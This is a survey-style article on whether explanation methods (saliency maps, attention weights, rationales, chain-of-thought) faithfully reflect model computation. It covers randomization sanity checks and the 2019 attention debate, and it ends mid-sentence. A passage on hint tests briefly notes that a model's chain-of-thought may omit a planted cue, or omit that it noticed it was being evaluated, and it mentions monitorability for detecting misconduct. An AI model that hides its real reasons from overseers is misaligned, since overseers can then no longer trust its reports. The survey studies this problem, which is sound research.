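# Disputes over whether model outputs count as explanations, from attention weights to reasoning traces

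## What it means for an output to explain a model

A neural network turns an input into an output through a long series of arithmetic operations on numbers it acquired in training. These numbers are unlabeled, so someone can look up every one of them and still have no idea why the network called a particular film review negative. Since the mid-2010s, researchers have offered outputs that a person can read as explanations: shaded maps of the input, weights taken from inside the network and, more recently, texts that language models write about their own answers. An explanation is an account of why and how a model produced a particular output. Researchers disagree about what such an account must satisfy, and many disputes over single methods stem from this disagreement.

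### Four candidate explanations of one film review

In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) reproduce a review that concludes "what a waste of time". Their small text classifier scored it 0.01, where 0 is negative and 1 is positive. Four kinds of output might be taken to explain such a score.

A saliency map shows the review with each word shaded by importance. Importance is usually measured by the gradient of the score with respect to the numbers that represent each word, which is the rate at which the score would change if those numbers changed very slightly. The word with the largest gradient gets the darkest shade. Saliency maps are one kind of feature attribution, which scores each part of the input by how much it contributed to the output. Other attribution methods delete a word and record the change in the score. LIME, a widely used method, runs the model on many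 altered copies of the review and fits a simple linear formula to the results.

Attention weights are part of the classifier's computation. The classifier turns each word into a list of numbers that also reflects the surrounding words, computes one weight per word so that the weights add up to one, and averages the lists using those weights. The last layer receives only this average, α₁h₁ + … + αₙhₙ, where h₁ to hₙ are the lists and α₁ to αₙ are the weights. The high weight on "waste" in this review suggests, but does not establish, that "waste" produced the verdict.

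A rationale is text offered as the reason for a model's answer, either selected from the input or written by a model. Here it might be the extract "what a waste of time", or a sentence such as "The reviewer regrets having stayed." Unlike Jain and Wallace's classifier, a language model can write such sentences. In *Can Large Language Models Explain Themselves?*, Huang, Mamidanna and colleagues (2023) studied explanations of this kind by having a model judge a review and then list the words that carry the sentiment.

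Chain-of-thought is step-by-step text that a language model writes before its final answer. For example, a model classifying a film review might write that the reviewer thought of leaving early and calls the film a waste of time, so the review is negative. Developers train some models by reinforcement learning to reason at length before they answer, and the long chains-of-thought of those models are called reasoning traces.

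*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026) sets out in symbols why the order of writing matters. Let x be the review and y the answer. A model that answers first draws y from p(y | x), the probability of each answer given the review, and then draws its rationale z from p(z | x, y), so z cannot have influenced y. With chain-of-thought, the model first draws its reasoning r from p(r | x) and then the answer from p(y | x, r), so the reasoning can affect the answer. But the model still has x, and may get its answer straight from the review whatever r contains. Chain-of-thought was first used to get more correct answers, and only later as an explanation.

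### Faithfulness, plausibility, completeness and simulatability

Faithfulness is the degree to which an explanation reflects the process that produced the output. Plausibility is the degree to which it convinces a human reader, whether or not it is faithful. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) argue for distinguishing the two. They build on earlier work, including Herman's (2017) *The Promise and Peril of Human Evaluation for Model Interpretability*, which contrasts descriptive explanations, which stay as close to the model as possible, with persuasive ones, which give up some of that closeness to appeal to the reader.

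Suppose the classifier had learned from a quirk of its training data that reviews containing the word "minutes" are usually negative, and that this alone produced the 0.01. The rationale "the reviewer calls the film a waste of time" would then be plausible but unfaithful, because most readers would accept it even though it does not describe how the classifier reached its score. A saliency map highlighting only "minutes" would be faithful but quite implausible, and a reader would probably suspect a bug in the map. *Is Attention Explanation?* (Bibal, Cardon and colleagues, 2022) points out that the most faithful explanation of a black box would be the black box itself, if explanations did not have to be understandable to people.

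Jacovi and Goldberg describe a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, together with an explanation, and takes the explanation for the model's reasoning. A plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case, because nothing about it prompts the judge to doubt it.

An explanation is complete if it names every important cause of the output. If "waste" and the remark about leaving the theatre both lowered the score, an explanation that mentions only "waste" is accurate but incomplete. Researchers disagree on whether such an omission makes an explanation less faithful. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) treats completeness as one of the properties of a faithful chain-of-thought. Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, argue that completeness and faithfulness should be kept separate, because a language model spreads its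 computation over many parts at once and any step-by-step account has to compress it and leave parts out.

Simulatability is how well someone given the explanation can predict the model's output. A reader who learns that the word "waste" determined the score will expect the score to rise if the line becomes "what a treat". *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) uses simulatability as the test of faithfulness, so a faithful explanation should help an observer predict the model's behaviour on related inputs. Simulatability can be measured, but an explanation can predict outputs well without correctly describing the computation. Rudin (2018) gives a counterexample in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*. Most models that predict reoffending use age and criminal history but do not explicitly use race. In the data she has seen, age and criminal history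 correlate with race, so a rule that predicts arrest from race alone could match such a model's outputs fairly well while being wrong about what the model computes.

Simulatability also differs from plausibility, and some evidence for this comes from tests on people. Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, collected over 2,100 predictions from students guessing a classifier's output, either on new inputs or on edited versions of inputs whose output and explanation they had seen. On film reviews, the students guessed right about 63 percent of the time before seeing any explanations, and none of the five explanation methods produced a statistically significant change. On census records, LIME added about 11 percentage points. The students' ratings of the explanations did not predict how much the explanations helped them with edited inputs. The study was small, with margins of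 error of roughly ten points either way on the film reviews, so it could have missed a modest benefit.

### Why experiments do not settle the question

Faithfulness cannot be measured directly because nobody has the true explanation to compare against. When a model's weights are open, researchers can record its computation completely, but they still lack an account of it that a person can follow, which is what an explanation should provide. Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that people cannot judge whether an explanation is faithful, because if they understood the model they would not need the explanation. They add that, for the same reason, nobody can collect a set of correct explanations to grade a method against.

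Testers therefore use proxies, quantities they can measure and expect to go along with faithfulness. Four sorts keep coming back, and all of them fit the film review:

- Agreement with another method. For this review the rank correlation between attention weights and gradients was only 0.29, where 0 means no correspondence and 1 a perfect match. The two methods cannot both have the order of importance right, but the number does not tell us which of them is wrong.
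- The effect of an intervention. The tester deletes "waste" to see whether the score rises, or keeps only "waste" to see whether it stays low. A review with a hole in it is unlike the training data, though, and the score may move for that reason.
- A person's predictions, as in Hase and Bansal's study. Rudin's rule about race could do well on this test. Researchers also now use language models in place of people, and *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) reports that these stand-ins can bypass the explanation.
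- Admission of a planted cue, also called a hint test. The tester adds a line such as "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is positive". If the model switches to "positive", the tester knows one cause of the answer, and checks whether the chain-of-thought mentions the professor. A chain that leaves him out is incomplete. Whether the rest of it is accurate, the test cannot show.

Parcalabescu and Frank (2023), in *On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations*, object that the tests of written explanations available at the time only compare a model's outputs with one another. Such tests measure whether the model is consistent with itself, but they don't examine what happened inside it. Sun trained models to do better on one measure of chain-of-thought faithfulness and found that the gains did not consistently carry over to other measures, which is evidence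 that the measures do not all track the same thing.

One way around the problem is to construct cases in which the true reason is known. *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics* (2025) edits facts inside a model, then checks whether a given metric prefers the explanation that fits the edit. Sun cautions that the "ground truth" in any constructed case stays tied to the particular task and construction. In the cases that matter most, the true reason is not known. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) notes that developers turn to interpretability tools precisely where they have no other way to check the answer, such as whether a model noticed that it was being evaluated but did not write so. Some later safety work sets a lower standard than explanation, called monitorability, which requires only that an observer can detect particular behaviour such as misconduct.

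### Three early positions

The main conceptual positions predate most of the tests. In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, Lipton (2016) complained that researchers called models interpretable without defining the term. He argued that the demand for interpretability arises because training optimises predictive accuracy, while the people who deploy a model also care about ethics, legality and changed conditions, which are hard to express as a formula.

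Lipton then distinguished transparency, which concerns how the model works, from post-hoc explanation, which concerns what else people can learn from it. Transparency in its strictest form, which Lipton calls simulatability, requires that a person could take the input and the model's parameters and carry out every step of the calculation in reasonable time. This is a much harder standard than predicting outputs with the help of an explanation, and a linear model with enough inputs fails it just as a deep network does. Post-hoc explanations include both saliency maps and written text. They can be useful even when the mechanism is unknown, and Lipton thinks they are the only sense in which human beings are interpretable. He also warned that developers who tune explanations to satisfy people may end up with misleading but plausible ones. He compared this to officials attributing admissions decisions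 to virtues such as "leadership", which often disguises discrimination.

The four outputs do not divide neatly into transparency and post-hoc justification. Attention weights are a working part of the model's mechanism, so Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, find it sensible to treat them as partial transparency, though people often read them like a saliency map. Chain-of-thought looks like a post-hoc justification but comes before the answer.

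Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, share Lipton's complaint and propose evaluating explanations by what people can do with them. The strongest evidence comes from real users doing the real task, such as doctors making diagnoses. Tests with lay people on a simplified task, such as predicting the model's output, provide the next strongest evidence. The easiest evaluation uses a formal proxy, such as the sparsity of a model, and involves no people. They recommend it mainly where human experiments have already validated the proxy. They also argue that some systems, such as a machine that sorts letters by postal code, need no explanation. Explanations are needed when nobody can fully specify the problem in advance. Safety is one example, because no one can list every way a complex system might fail.

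Jacovi and Goldberg argue against judging explanations by how much they help users perform a task. They imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would find the highlighted words more convincing, so they would accept more of the right answers and perform better, even though the highlights had nothing to do with how the model decided. The system would help a doctor who only wants to know when to trust the model, but it would be useless for explaining why the model decided as it did. I think the example shows that users' performance can measure an explanation's usefulness but not its faithfulness.

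Rudin takes the hardest line, arguing that people making high-stakes decisions, such as bail or parole, should use models a person can read instead of explaining black boxes. She reasons that an explanation that matched the black box perfectly would make the black box unnecessary, so every explanation must be wrong somewhere. If an explanation agrees with the model 90 percent of the time, the user cannot tell which 10 percent of cases it gets wrong. She adds that saliency maps show which parts of an image a network uses but not how it uses them. In her example, the maps for "Siberian husky" and "transverse flute" on the same photograph look essentially alike. She would rename many so-called explanations "summaries of predictions".

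Data from Broward County, Florida, support her alternative. Three if-then rules about age, sex and prior offences had error rates similar to those of COMPAS, a proprietary score that American courts use and that takes more than 130 factors into account. She suggested a ban on deploying black boxes for certain high-stakes decisions when an equally good interpretable model exists. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021), which she co-wrote, restates the proposal and puts the burden of proof on the deployer.

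That evidence comes mostly from tables with meaningful columns, however. Rudin grants that deep learning has brought major performance gains in computer vision, where interpretability is much harder to define. Free text is closer to images than to court records in this respect, so her argument does not remove the need to explain language models. Jacovi and Goldberg accept her premise that no explanation matches its model everywhere, and conclude that researchers should measure how faithful an explanation is. They also do not accept without evidence that a method is "inherently interpretable". Researchers had made that claim about attention mechanisms before experiments in 2019 cast doubt on it.

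## Saliency maps and the tests on randomized models

The first of these disputes began with image classifiers. In *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013) wanted to rank the pixels of a photograph by their influence on the score a network gives to a class such as "dog". If the score were a weighted sum of the pixels, S(I) = w·I + b, the size of each weight in w would show how much its pixel matters. A deep network is more complicated, but very close to a particular image I₀, a weighted sum approximates its score. The weights are the gradient, w = ∂S/∂I at I₀, which one backward pass through the network computes for every pixel.

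A colour pixel has three values, so it has three derivatives. Simonyan and colleagues set the pixel's brightness in the map to the largest absolute value among these derivatives. The map therefore does not show whether brightening a pixel would raise or lower the score.

They expected bright pixels to lie on the object, and entered an object-localisation contest with boxes derived from their maps. Their error rate was 46.4 percent, against 29.9 percent for the winner, whose method, unlike theirs, was trained on marked object locations. The contest measured whether a map finds the object, which is different from whether it is faithful to what the network used. If a network recognised fishing boats by the water around them, a faithful map would highlight the water and do badly in the contest.

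### Later methods and integrated gradients

Plain gradient maps look noisy, and several groups modified them:

- Gradient times input multiplies each derivative by the pixel's own value, much as one would multiply weight by value in a linear model.
- Guided backpropagation, from *Striving for Simplicity* (2014), alters the backward pass. Many networks contain ReLU units, which compute max(z, 0) and so turn negative numbers into zero. An ordinary backward pass stops at each ReLU that was off for this image. Guided backpropagation also sets every negative gradient to zero on the way down.
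- *SmoothGrad* (2017) adds random noise to many copies of the image and averages their maps. The noise is usually 10 to 20 percent of the range of pixel values, according to the review *White Box Methods for Explanations of Convolutional Neural Networks* (2021).
- Grad-CAM, which Selvaraju and colleagues introduced in 2016, works on the last convolutional layer, where the network holds a stack of coarse grids. It averages the gradient of the class score over each grid, adds the grids up with those averages as weights, and drops negative values. Multiplying the result by a guided backpropagation map restores the fine detail, and the product goes by the name of guided Grad-CAM.

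Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) proposed integrated gradients in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* to address a different problem. The gradient can be zero for a feature that clearly affected the output. Their example is a network with a single input, f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), whose output equals x until x = 1 and stays at 1 from there on. At x = 2, the gradient and gradient times input are both 0, even though the output is 1 there and 0 at x = 0.

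Their method compares the input x with a baseline x′ that stands for the absence of any feature, typically a black image. It accumulates the gradients along the straight line from the baseline to the input:

IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ [∂F(x′ + α(x − x′)) / ∂xᵢ] dα

F is the network's output, i indexes the input features, and α runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the input. In the example, the baseline is 0, so the line consists of the points 2α. F's slope is 1 along the first half of the line and 0 along the second, so the integral is ½ and the attribution is (2 − 0) × ½ = 1.

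Both numbers are correct. The gradient measures how a slight change to x would affect the output at x = 2, and here it would have no effect. Integrated gradients measures how much of the difference between f(2) and f(0) is due to x, which is all of it because x is the only input. Someone who asks why the model gave this output could reasonably be asking for either.

The attributions from integrated gradients always add up to F(x) − F(x′). Sundararajan and colleagues (2017) call this property completeness, but it does not guarantee that an explanation names every important cause. They also required that two networks computing the same function receive the same attributions, and argued that only their method satisfies a short list of such axioms. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023), in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, report that others later found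 counterexamples to the original uniqueness claims, and prove uniqueness under four other sets of axioms. The 2017 paper itself includes a case where the axioms leave the choice of method open to judgment. For the function min(x₁, x₂) with baseline (0, 0) and input (1, 3), integrated gradients gives all the credit to x₁, while the Shapley–Shubik method from economics gives half to each. Sundararajan and colleagues call preferring one result "somewhat subjective".

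Sundararajan, Taly and Yan chose axioms because no experiment they could think of could separate a bad map from a badly behaved model or an odd input. Scrambling the pixels that a map ranks highest produces an image unlike the training data, just as deleting a word from a film review produces unusual text. If the map misses the object, the map may be wrong, or the network may really have used the background.

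Most other comparisons at the time judged the maps by eye. *Striving for Simplicity* recommended guided backpropagation for its "cleaner visualizations", and *SmoothGrad* reported better "visual coherence". The reason given in *SmoothGrad* was that there was "no ground truth to allow for quantitative evaluation". Chaszczewicz (2023) quotes this in *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?*, where saliency maps are the first case of a pattern she finds across explanation methods. A sharp map that highlighted the object in the image therefore counted in a method's favour, whether or not the map depended on the network.

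### The 2018 tests

*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) proposed a requirement much weaker than faithfulness. A map that explains what a network has learned should change if the network has instead learned nothing or something else.

"Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps" describes a weight-randomization test that replaces a trained network's weights with random numbers, starting at the layer nearest the output and working back toward the input until no learned weights remain. After each step, the test redraws the map for the same image and compares it with the original. A second version randomizes one layer at a time and leaves the others as trained. The networks tested were Inception v3, trained on ImageNet photographs, and small networks trained on handwritten digits (MNIST) and pictures of clothing (Fashion MNIST).

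In the label-randomization test, Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the labels of the training images and trained a new network until it matched more than 95 percent of the shuffled labels. Such a network has memorized its training set and does no better than chance on new images. In their example of a hospital model, if someone assigned diagnoses to CT scans at random and the maps stayed the same, the maps could not have explained how scans relate to diagnoses.

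"Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps" compared maps using four measures. Two were Spearman rank correlations between the maps' pixels, one using signed attributions and the other their absolute values. The third, the structural similarity index (SSIM), compares small patches by their means, variances and covariance. The fourth correlates histograms of the directions in which brightness changes across each map. A gradient map compared with pure noise scored close to zero on all four.

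Adebayo and colleagues judged that plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed. Guided backpropagation and guided Grad-CAM failed because their maps hardly changed, however many layers were randomized. For a network that estimates children's bone age from X-rays, guided backpropagation produced virtually indistinguishable maps before and after complete randomization. Its maps changed somewhat for a digit classifier trained on shuffled labels, but they still marked most of the digit as evidence.

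Gradient times input and integrated gradients gave mixed results. The outline of a bird stayed visible after several blocks of the network had been randomized, and the rank correlation on absolute values stayed high. With the signs kept, the correlation fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomized. Grad-CAM passed, but its result was also ambiguous, because its SSIM scores on ImageNet were at the top of the range, alongside those of the two methods that failed, which indicates little change.

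Part of the explanation is that some of these methods behave like edge detectors, old image-processing tools that trace outlines and involve no model at all. Adebayo and colleagues show how this can happen in a network with one 3 × 3 filter, a ReLU and a sum. The gradient at a pixel depends only on which ReLUs are on in its immediate neighbourhood. In a uniform area the pattern is the same everywhere, and at an edge it differs, so even a random filter draws edges. Methods that multiply by the input have a further reason to reproduce the picture. For a linear model w·x and a zero baseline, integrated gradients gives each pixel wᵢxᵢ, which for random w is a noisy copy of the image. (The paper has half that value, a slip that does not affect the argument.)

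Adebayo and colleagues concluded that methods failing the tests are unfit for any task that depends on the model, such as debugging it. They also called the work a step towards better evaluation "rather than a verdict on existing methods". But many readers took it as a verdict, and researchers soon began advertising that their methods passed, as in the title of *A Simple Saliency Method That Passes the Sanity Checks* (2019).

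### Signs and black pixels

The first reply appeared before the full paper. In *A Note about*, Sundararajan and Taly (2018) responded to a workshop paper by Adebayo and colleagues that had reported early results of the weight test. Sundararajan and Taly had helped invent integrated gradients, and they defended only that method, using only MNIST digits.

They traced the high correlations to two choices. One was the use of absolute values, which treats a pixel that counts strongly for "8" the same as one that counts strongly against it. The other concerned black pixels, which make up nearly 80 percent of a typical MNIST image. Because these pixels equal the baseline, their attribution is always exactly zero. Two maps of the same digit therefore share hundreds of zeros whatever the networks do, and shared zeros raise a rank correlation. In a simulation with random positive numbers, the correlation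 exceeded 0.8 when half the entries were zero in both lists.

Sundararajan and Taly then repeated the test on 50 digits. The correlation dropped to 0.0 when they kept the signs. When they used absolute values but excluded the black pixels, it fell sharply once they randomized the output layer, then levelled off around 0.4. They explained this remainder by noting that multiplying the same image by two unrelated random vectors gives an average correlation of 0.424.

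The full paper reports correlations with and without signs, and both teams' measurements show that the signed values of integrated gradients depend on the weights. The reply is less convincing about the picture a person sees. Adebayo and colleagues also found the resemblance using SSIM and the histogram measure, which they computed on ImageNet without taking absolute values. Black pixels inflate a statistic, but the zeros they force around a digit are also one reason the map of a random network still looks like the digit. Sundararajan and Taly recommend showing positive and negative attributions in separate colours. Adebayo and colleagues tried a two-colour display in the label test and found the shape of the input still prominent. Sundararajan and Taly say explicitly that their reply does not show attribution methods to be trustworthy, and it does not affect the finding that guided backpropagation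 failed.

### The task as a confounder

Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, examined guided backpropagation. An MNIST image contains only a digit, so a correct map for a trained network should highlight the digit, and a random network may well respond to it too. The two maps would then match even if the method were perfect. ImageNet photographs, which often show one centred object, may have the same effect.

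They describe the task as a confounder, a factor that influences both sides of a comparison: it determines what the trained network learns and also which images the tester uses. To control for it, they average over tasks. Let S(x; M) be the map for image x and network M, let Mₜ be a network trained on task t, and let M′ be a random one. The effect of training on the map is then

Λ(x) = Σₜ [S(x; Mₜ) − S(x; M′)] × Pr(T = t | X = x)

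where the last factor is the probability of each task given the image. The 2018 test corresponds to using only the natural task.

Yona and Greenfeld constructed tasks in which a trained network should rely on a particular part of the image. In one, they deleted the bottom half of each digit in a randomly chosen half of the dataset and trained a network to tell cut digits from whole ones. In another, they placed two small photographs side by side, for example an espresso and a baboon, and the label depended only on the photograph from the espresso's group of classes. The random network's maps highlighted both photographs, while the trained network's maps highlighted only the espresso. Plain gradients and guided backpropagation passed the randomization test on these tasks.

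This refutes the strong reading of the 2018 result, that guided backpropagation doesn't depend on the model at all. The evidence is mainly example maps compared by eye, which the 2018 paper warned against, though here the experimenters knew which object mattered. The earlier finding still holds for ordinary tasks, where someone looking at a guided backpropagation map of a normal digit can't tell whether the network has learned anything. The revised criterion is also easy to meet, because the sum will normally be nonzero if the maps differ on even one task. Almost any method that uses the network would therefore pass, though an edge detector would fail. Yona and Greenfeld similarly conclude that, done carefully, the check may be too weak to choose between existing methods.

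### Noise and partial randomization

In *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022) criticized the measurement used in the randomization test. The team included several developers of layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), a method that passes the output score back through the network layer by layer. They started from a conflict between the randomization test and a second test, in which they blurred the 30 regions that a map ranked highest and recorded how far the network's score fell, using 1,000 ImageNet images. Guided backpropagation and several versions of LRP clearly beat plain gradients, gradient times input and integrated gradients on this second test. On the randomization test, the gradient methods beat guided backpropagation.

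Noise accounts for some of this. SSIM contains the factor

(2σ_AB + C₂) / (σ_A² + σ_B² + C₂)

where σ_AB is the covariance between matching patches of the two maps, σ_A² and σ_B² are their variances, and C₂ is a constant. If the covariance is zero, only C₂ remains on top and the score can be very small. Random noise has zero covariance with everything, so a method that outputs fresh noise each time gets an excellent result. Gradients in deep ReLU networks statistically resemble noise, and Binder and colleagues argue that this helps gradient maps to their good scores. A low similarity could mean that the map depends on the weights or merely that it is noisy, and the test cannot separate the two.

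Binder and colleagues also argue that randomizing a network from the top can preserve much of what it computed, in which case a faithful map should change little. The network can be written as g(φ(x)), where the lower part φ keeps its learned weights and the upper part g is randomized. If a pixel doesn't affect φ's output, it can't affect g's, so a faithful map should leave that pixel dark both before and after randomization. Strong signals from φ also tend to stay strong. By one of their theorems, if one group of activations is at least ten times as strong as another group with the same number of activations, the weaker group has only about a 3 percent chance of outweighing a positive contribution from the stronger group after random weighting. Some architectures, such as ResNets, preserve even more because skip connections copy signals past a layer. When Binder and colleagues randomized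 a single layer of a ResNet-34, its scores for the 1,000 classes still correlated with the original ones.

This explains why good methods may score poorly halfway through the procedure. Once every layer was random, however, no learned φ remained, so it does not explain why guided backpropagation maps survived. The likelier reason, which Adebayo and colleagues cite from earlier theoretical work, is that guided backpropagation partly reconstructs its input. Such a reconstruction might even do well when testers cover regions, since hiding the outlines of the only object in a photograph usually lowers the model's score. Binder and colleagues concede that blurred patches produce implausible images too, so their comparison test is not definitive.

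They accept the 2018 premise that changing the parameters should change the explanation. They recommend using the test only as a yes-or-no check for whether randomization has an effect, and never to rank the methods that pass.

### Repaired versions

Hedström, Weber and colleagues (2024), two of whom also co-wrote the previous critique, tried to repair the graded version of the test in *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. Their Smooth test averages each map over 50 noisy copies of the input before comparing maps, and randomizes the network from the bottom layer up. As expected, this worsened the results of noisy methods most. But the widest gap in SSIM between methods shrank only from about 0.38 to 0.34 on one network and from about 0.50 to 0.46 on another. The noise that averaging removes therefore explains a small part of the original differences.

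Their Efficient test drops the comparison of maps. It measures how disordered a map is by ξ, the entropy of a histogram of its values, and computes

[ξ(map of the random network) − ξ(map of the trained network)] / ξ(map of the trained network)

A positive result means that the map became more disordered when the network did. The rankings of ten methods differed greatly between the original test and the Efficient test, with guided backpropagation moving above plain gradients. A control that assigned attributions at random usually ranked low, as it should, but in some settings it outranked Grad-CAM, SmoothGrad or a version of LRP.

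Hedström and colleagues scored each test for how consistently it behaved under minor and severe disturbances, with 1 as a perfect score. The repaired tests usually did better, in one MNIST setting by 0.740 to 0.600. In another setting, with a larger ImageNet network, the scores were 0.651 and 0.650. No version came near 1, and consistency does not establish that a test measures faithfulness. The Efficient test also adds the assumption that a faithful map of a random network must have higher entropy.

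Hedström and colleagues say that all the tested methods, including guided backpropagation, pass the yes-or-no test because their maps changed to some degree under randomization. Adebayo and colleagues had required a substantial change. Much of the disagreement about which methods pass is about how much change to require, and nobody has derived that threshold from what users need the maps for.

### The tests in 2025 and 2026

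Researchers still run the tests routinely. *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a systematic review of ways to evaluate explanations, lists weight randomization and its variants among measures of fidelity. *Explainable embeddings with Distance Explainer* (2025) applies weight randomization through Quantus, a software library that offers top-down, bottom-up and single-layer randomization. *On the Effectiveness of Methods and Metrics for Explainable AI* (2025) uses the Efficient version for remote-sensing images.

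Papers differ more in what they conclude from the test than in how they run it. *Explainable embeddings with Distance Explainer* infers from low correlations that its maps depend on the learned parameters, which is as much as the test can support. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) goes further and takes low similarity to suggest that the highlighted regions "are indeed what the model sees". That does not follow, because a map of pure noise would also have low similarity.

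Some newer work cites the objections but adopts only part of the remedy. *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) acknowledges the problems of top-down randomization and uses the test only as a "complementary diagnostic tool". It randomizes the last three layers of a network, measures the change with SSIM alone, and treats lower values as a sign of stronger dependence on the weights. *Playing the network backward* (2026) randomizes the whole network and leaves out SSIM because of Binder and colleagues' findings. But it keeps a rank correlation on absolute values, which Sundararajan and Taly objected to in 2018 and on which noise also scores well.

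The choice of measure can decide the outcome of a randomization test, as *qZACH-ViT* (2026) shows for a medical image classifier with maps built into the model. After full randomization, the cosine similarity between the old and new maps was 0.963, where 1 means that they point in exactly the same direction. Taken alone, this would suggest that the maps do not depend on the weights, but the rank correlation between image patches was negative, and the most important tenth of the patches overlapped by 0.109, about the 0.10 expected by chance. *qZACH-ViT* attributes the high cosine similarity to the maps being smooth and never negative, and warns against relying on it alone.

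*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a taxonomy with a checklist for reporting results, treats passing both 2018 tests as necessary but not sufficient for calling a method an explanation, since a method can pass both and still be uninformative for the task. It names guided backpropagation's failure under random weights as the most discussed finding from those tests, although Yona and Greenfeld found tasks in 2021 on which the method passes.

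## The 2019 exchange over attention weights

Attention weights seemed to avoid the problem that guided backpropagation had in 2018. A saliency method is applied to a network from outside, and its map may depend on little besides the image. A classifier with attention computes the weights itself and cannot produce its output without them, so many language researchers read the weights as explanations. In *Understanding Neural Networks through Representation Erasure*, Li, Monroe and Jurafsky (2016) wrote that "attention provides an important way to explain the workings of neural models". Jain and Wallace quote this as the common view and add in a footnote that Wallace had presented attention this way in 2016.

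People on both sides of the dispute became interested in it through work on medical text. In Jain and Wiegreffe's joint 2023 talk, *Is "Attention = Explanation"?*, Jain recalled wanting to help curators find the relevant parts of medical documents. Wiegreffe had worked on a model that assigns diagnosis codes to hospital notes and highlights the phrases behind each code.

### How a recurrent classifier computes attention

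The classifiers in the 2019 papers mostly read a text with a bidirectional LSTM, or BiLSTM. The calculation runs as follows:

1. The network replaces each word with a list of numbers. An LSTM then goes through the text one word at a time, updating a running list that carries forward what came before. A BiLSTM does this once in each direction and joins the two results for word t into a hidden state, hₜ. This part of the network is the encoder.
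2. A small trained layer gives each hidden state a score, sₜ = v·tanh(Whₜ + b), where W, b and v hold numbers acquired in training.
3. The softmax function turns the scores into positive weights that add up to one, αₜ = exp(sₜ) / Σⱼ exp(sⱼ). Scores of 2, 1 and 0 become weights of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09.
4. The last layer receives the weighted sum h_α = Σₜ αₜhₜ and computes the output ŷ = σ(θ·h_α), where θ is another trained list and σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1.

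The weights in step 3 belong to hidden states, but heatmaps show them over words. Each hidden state also carries information about other words. Wiegreffe and Pinter (2020), in *Explaining machine learning models for natural language*, imagine that the hidden state at "movie" comes 80 percent from "movie" and 20 percent from "the" and "good". A high weight there would not mean that "movie" alone was important.

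Much of the dispute concerned a consequence of step 4. The last layer only multiplies and adds before applying σ, so θ·h_α equals Σₜ αₜ(θ·hₜ). Each position in the text therefore has a single value, θ·hₜ, and the output depends only on the weighted average of those values. Suppose a text has three tokens with the values 2, 0 and 1. The weights (0.5, 0.5, 0) and (0, 0, 1) both give an average of 1 and an output of σ(1), about 0.73, although their heatmaps have no highlighted token in common. Every weighting of the form (a, a, 1 − 2a), including equal weights on all three tokens, gives the same output.

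A longer text allows a wider range of alternative weightings that give the same output, because the output fixes only one number while every token has its own weight. The range narrows when the weighted average is close to the highest value. For example, to get 1.9 from tokens with the values 2, 0 and 1, a weighting must put at least 90 percent on the first token.

### Jain and Wallace's two requirements

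Jain and Wallace reasoned that if attention weights explain predictions, they should agree with other measures of how much each word matters. Different weights should also lead to a different prediction, since otherwise they would be an equally plausible explanation of the same output.

They tested this on eight classification datasets and two question-answering collections. The classification tasks included judging the sentiment of film reviews (IMDB) and single sentences (the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, or SST), telling hockey posts from baseball posts (20 Newsgroups), and recognising diabetes in hospital discharge summaries that average 1,858 tokens. Besides the BiLSTM, they tried a convolutional encoder, which processes a few neighbouring words at a time, and an "averaging" encoder, which processes each word separately. All three encoders had an attention layer on top.

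To test the agreement requirement, they compared attention with gradients and with leave-one-out scores, which measure how much deleting a word changes the output. They measured agreement with Kendall's τ, which is the share of word pairs that two methods rank in the same order minus the share they rank in opposite orders. A τ of 0.4 means that the methods agree on about 70 percent of pairs, compared with 50 percent by chance.

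With the BiLSTM, the average correlation between attention and gradients was 0.34 for negative and 0.36 for positive sentences in SST, and 0.07 and 0.21 for the two classes in 20 Newsgroups. With the averaging encoder, it rose to about 0.6 on SST and to between 0.75 and 0.79 on 20 Newsgroups. A revised preprint from the same year shows the same pattern with somewhat different figures (about 0.40 on SST and 0.08 to 0.13 on 20 Newsgroups for the BiLSTM, and 0.65 or more on both for averaging). The obvious interpretation is that the encoder causes the weak correlation. When the hidden state for "waste" contains only "waste", a weight on that position is also a weight on the word, but a BiLSTM mixes information from the surrounding words into the hidden state.

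Jain and Wallace acknowledge that gradients are not ground truth, but they report that gradients and leave-one-out scores agreed with each other better than either agreed with BiLSTM attention, by 0.2 to 0.25 on average. Their gradient calculation holds the attention weights fixed, so it leaves out any effect a word has by drawing weight away from other words. Leave-one-out scores include this effect because the whole model runs again without the word, yet they correlated with attention no better than the gradients did, at 0.27 and 0.32 on SST.

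### Shuffled and adversarial weights

To test the other requirement, Jain and Wallace kept a trained model's hidden states fixed and changed only the attention weights. In the permutation test, they shuffled the weights for each text 100 times and took the median change in the output. For the film review with the line "what a waste of time", the median change was 0.006. They found many texts where shuffling made little difference even though one word had a large share of the attention.

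They then searched for adversarial weights, meaning weights as different as possible from the originals that leave the output nearly unchanged. For text classification the output could move by at most 0.01, and for question answering by 0.05. They measured the difference between two sets of weights by the Jensen–Shannon divergence,

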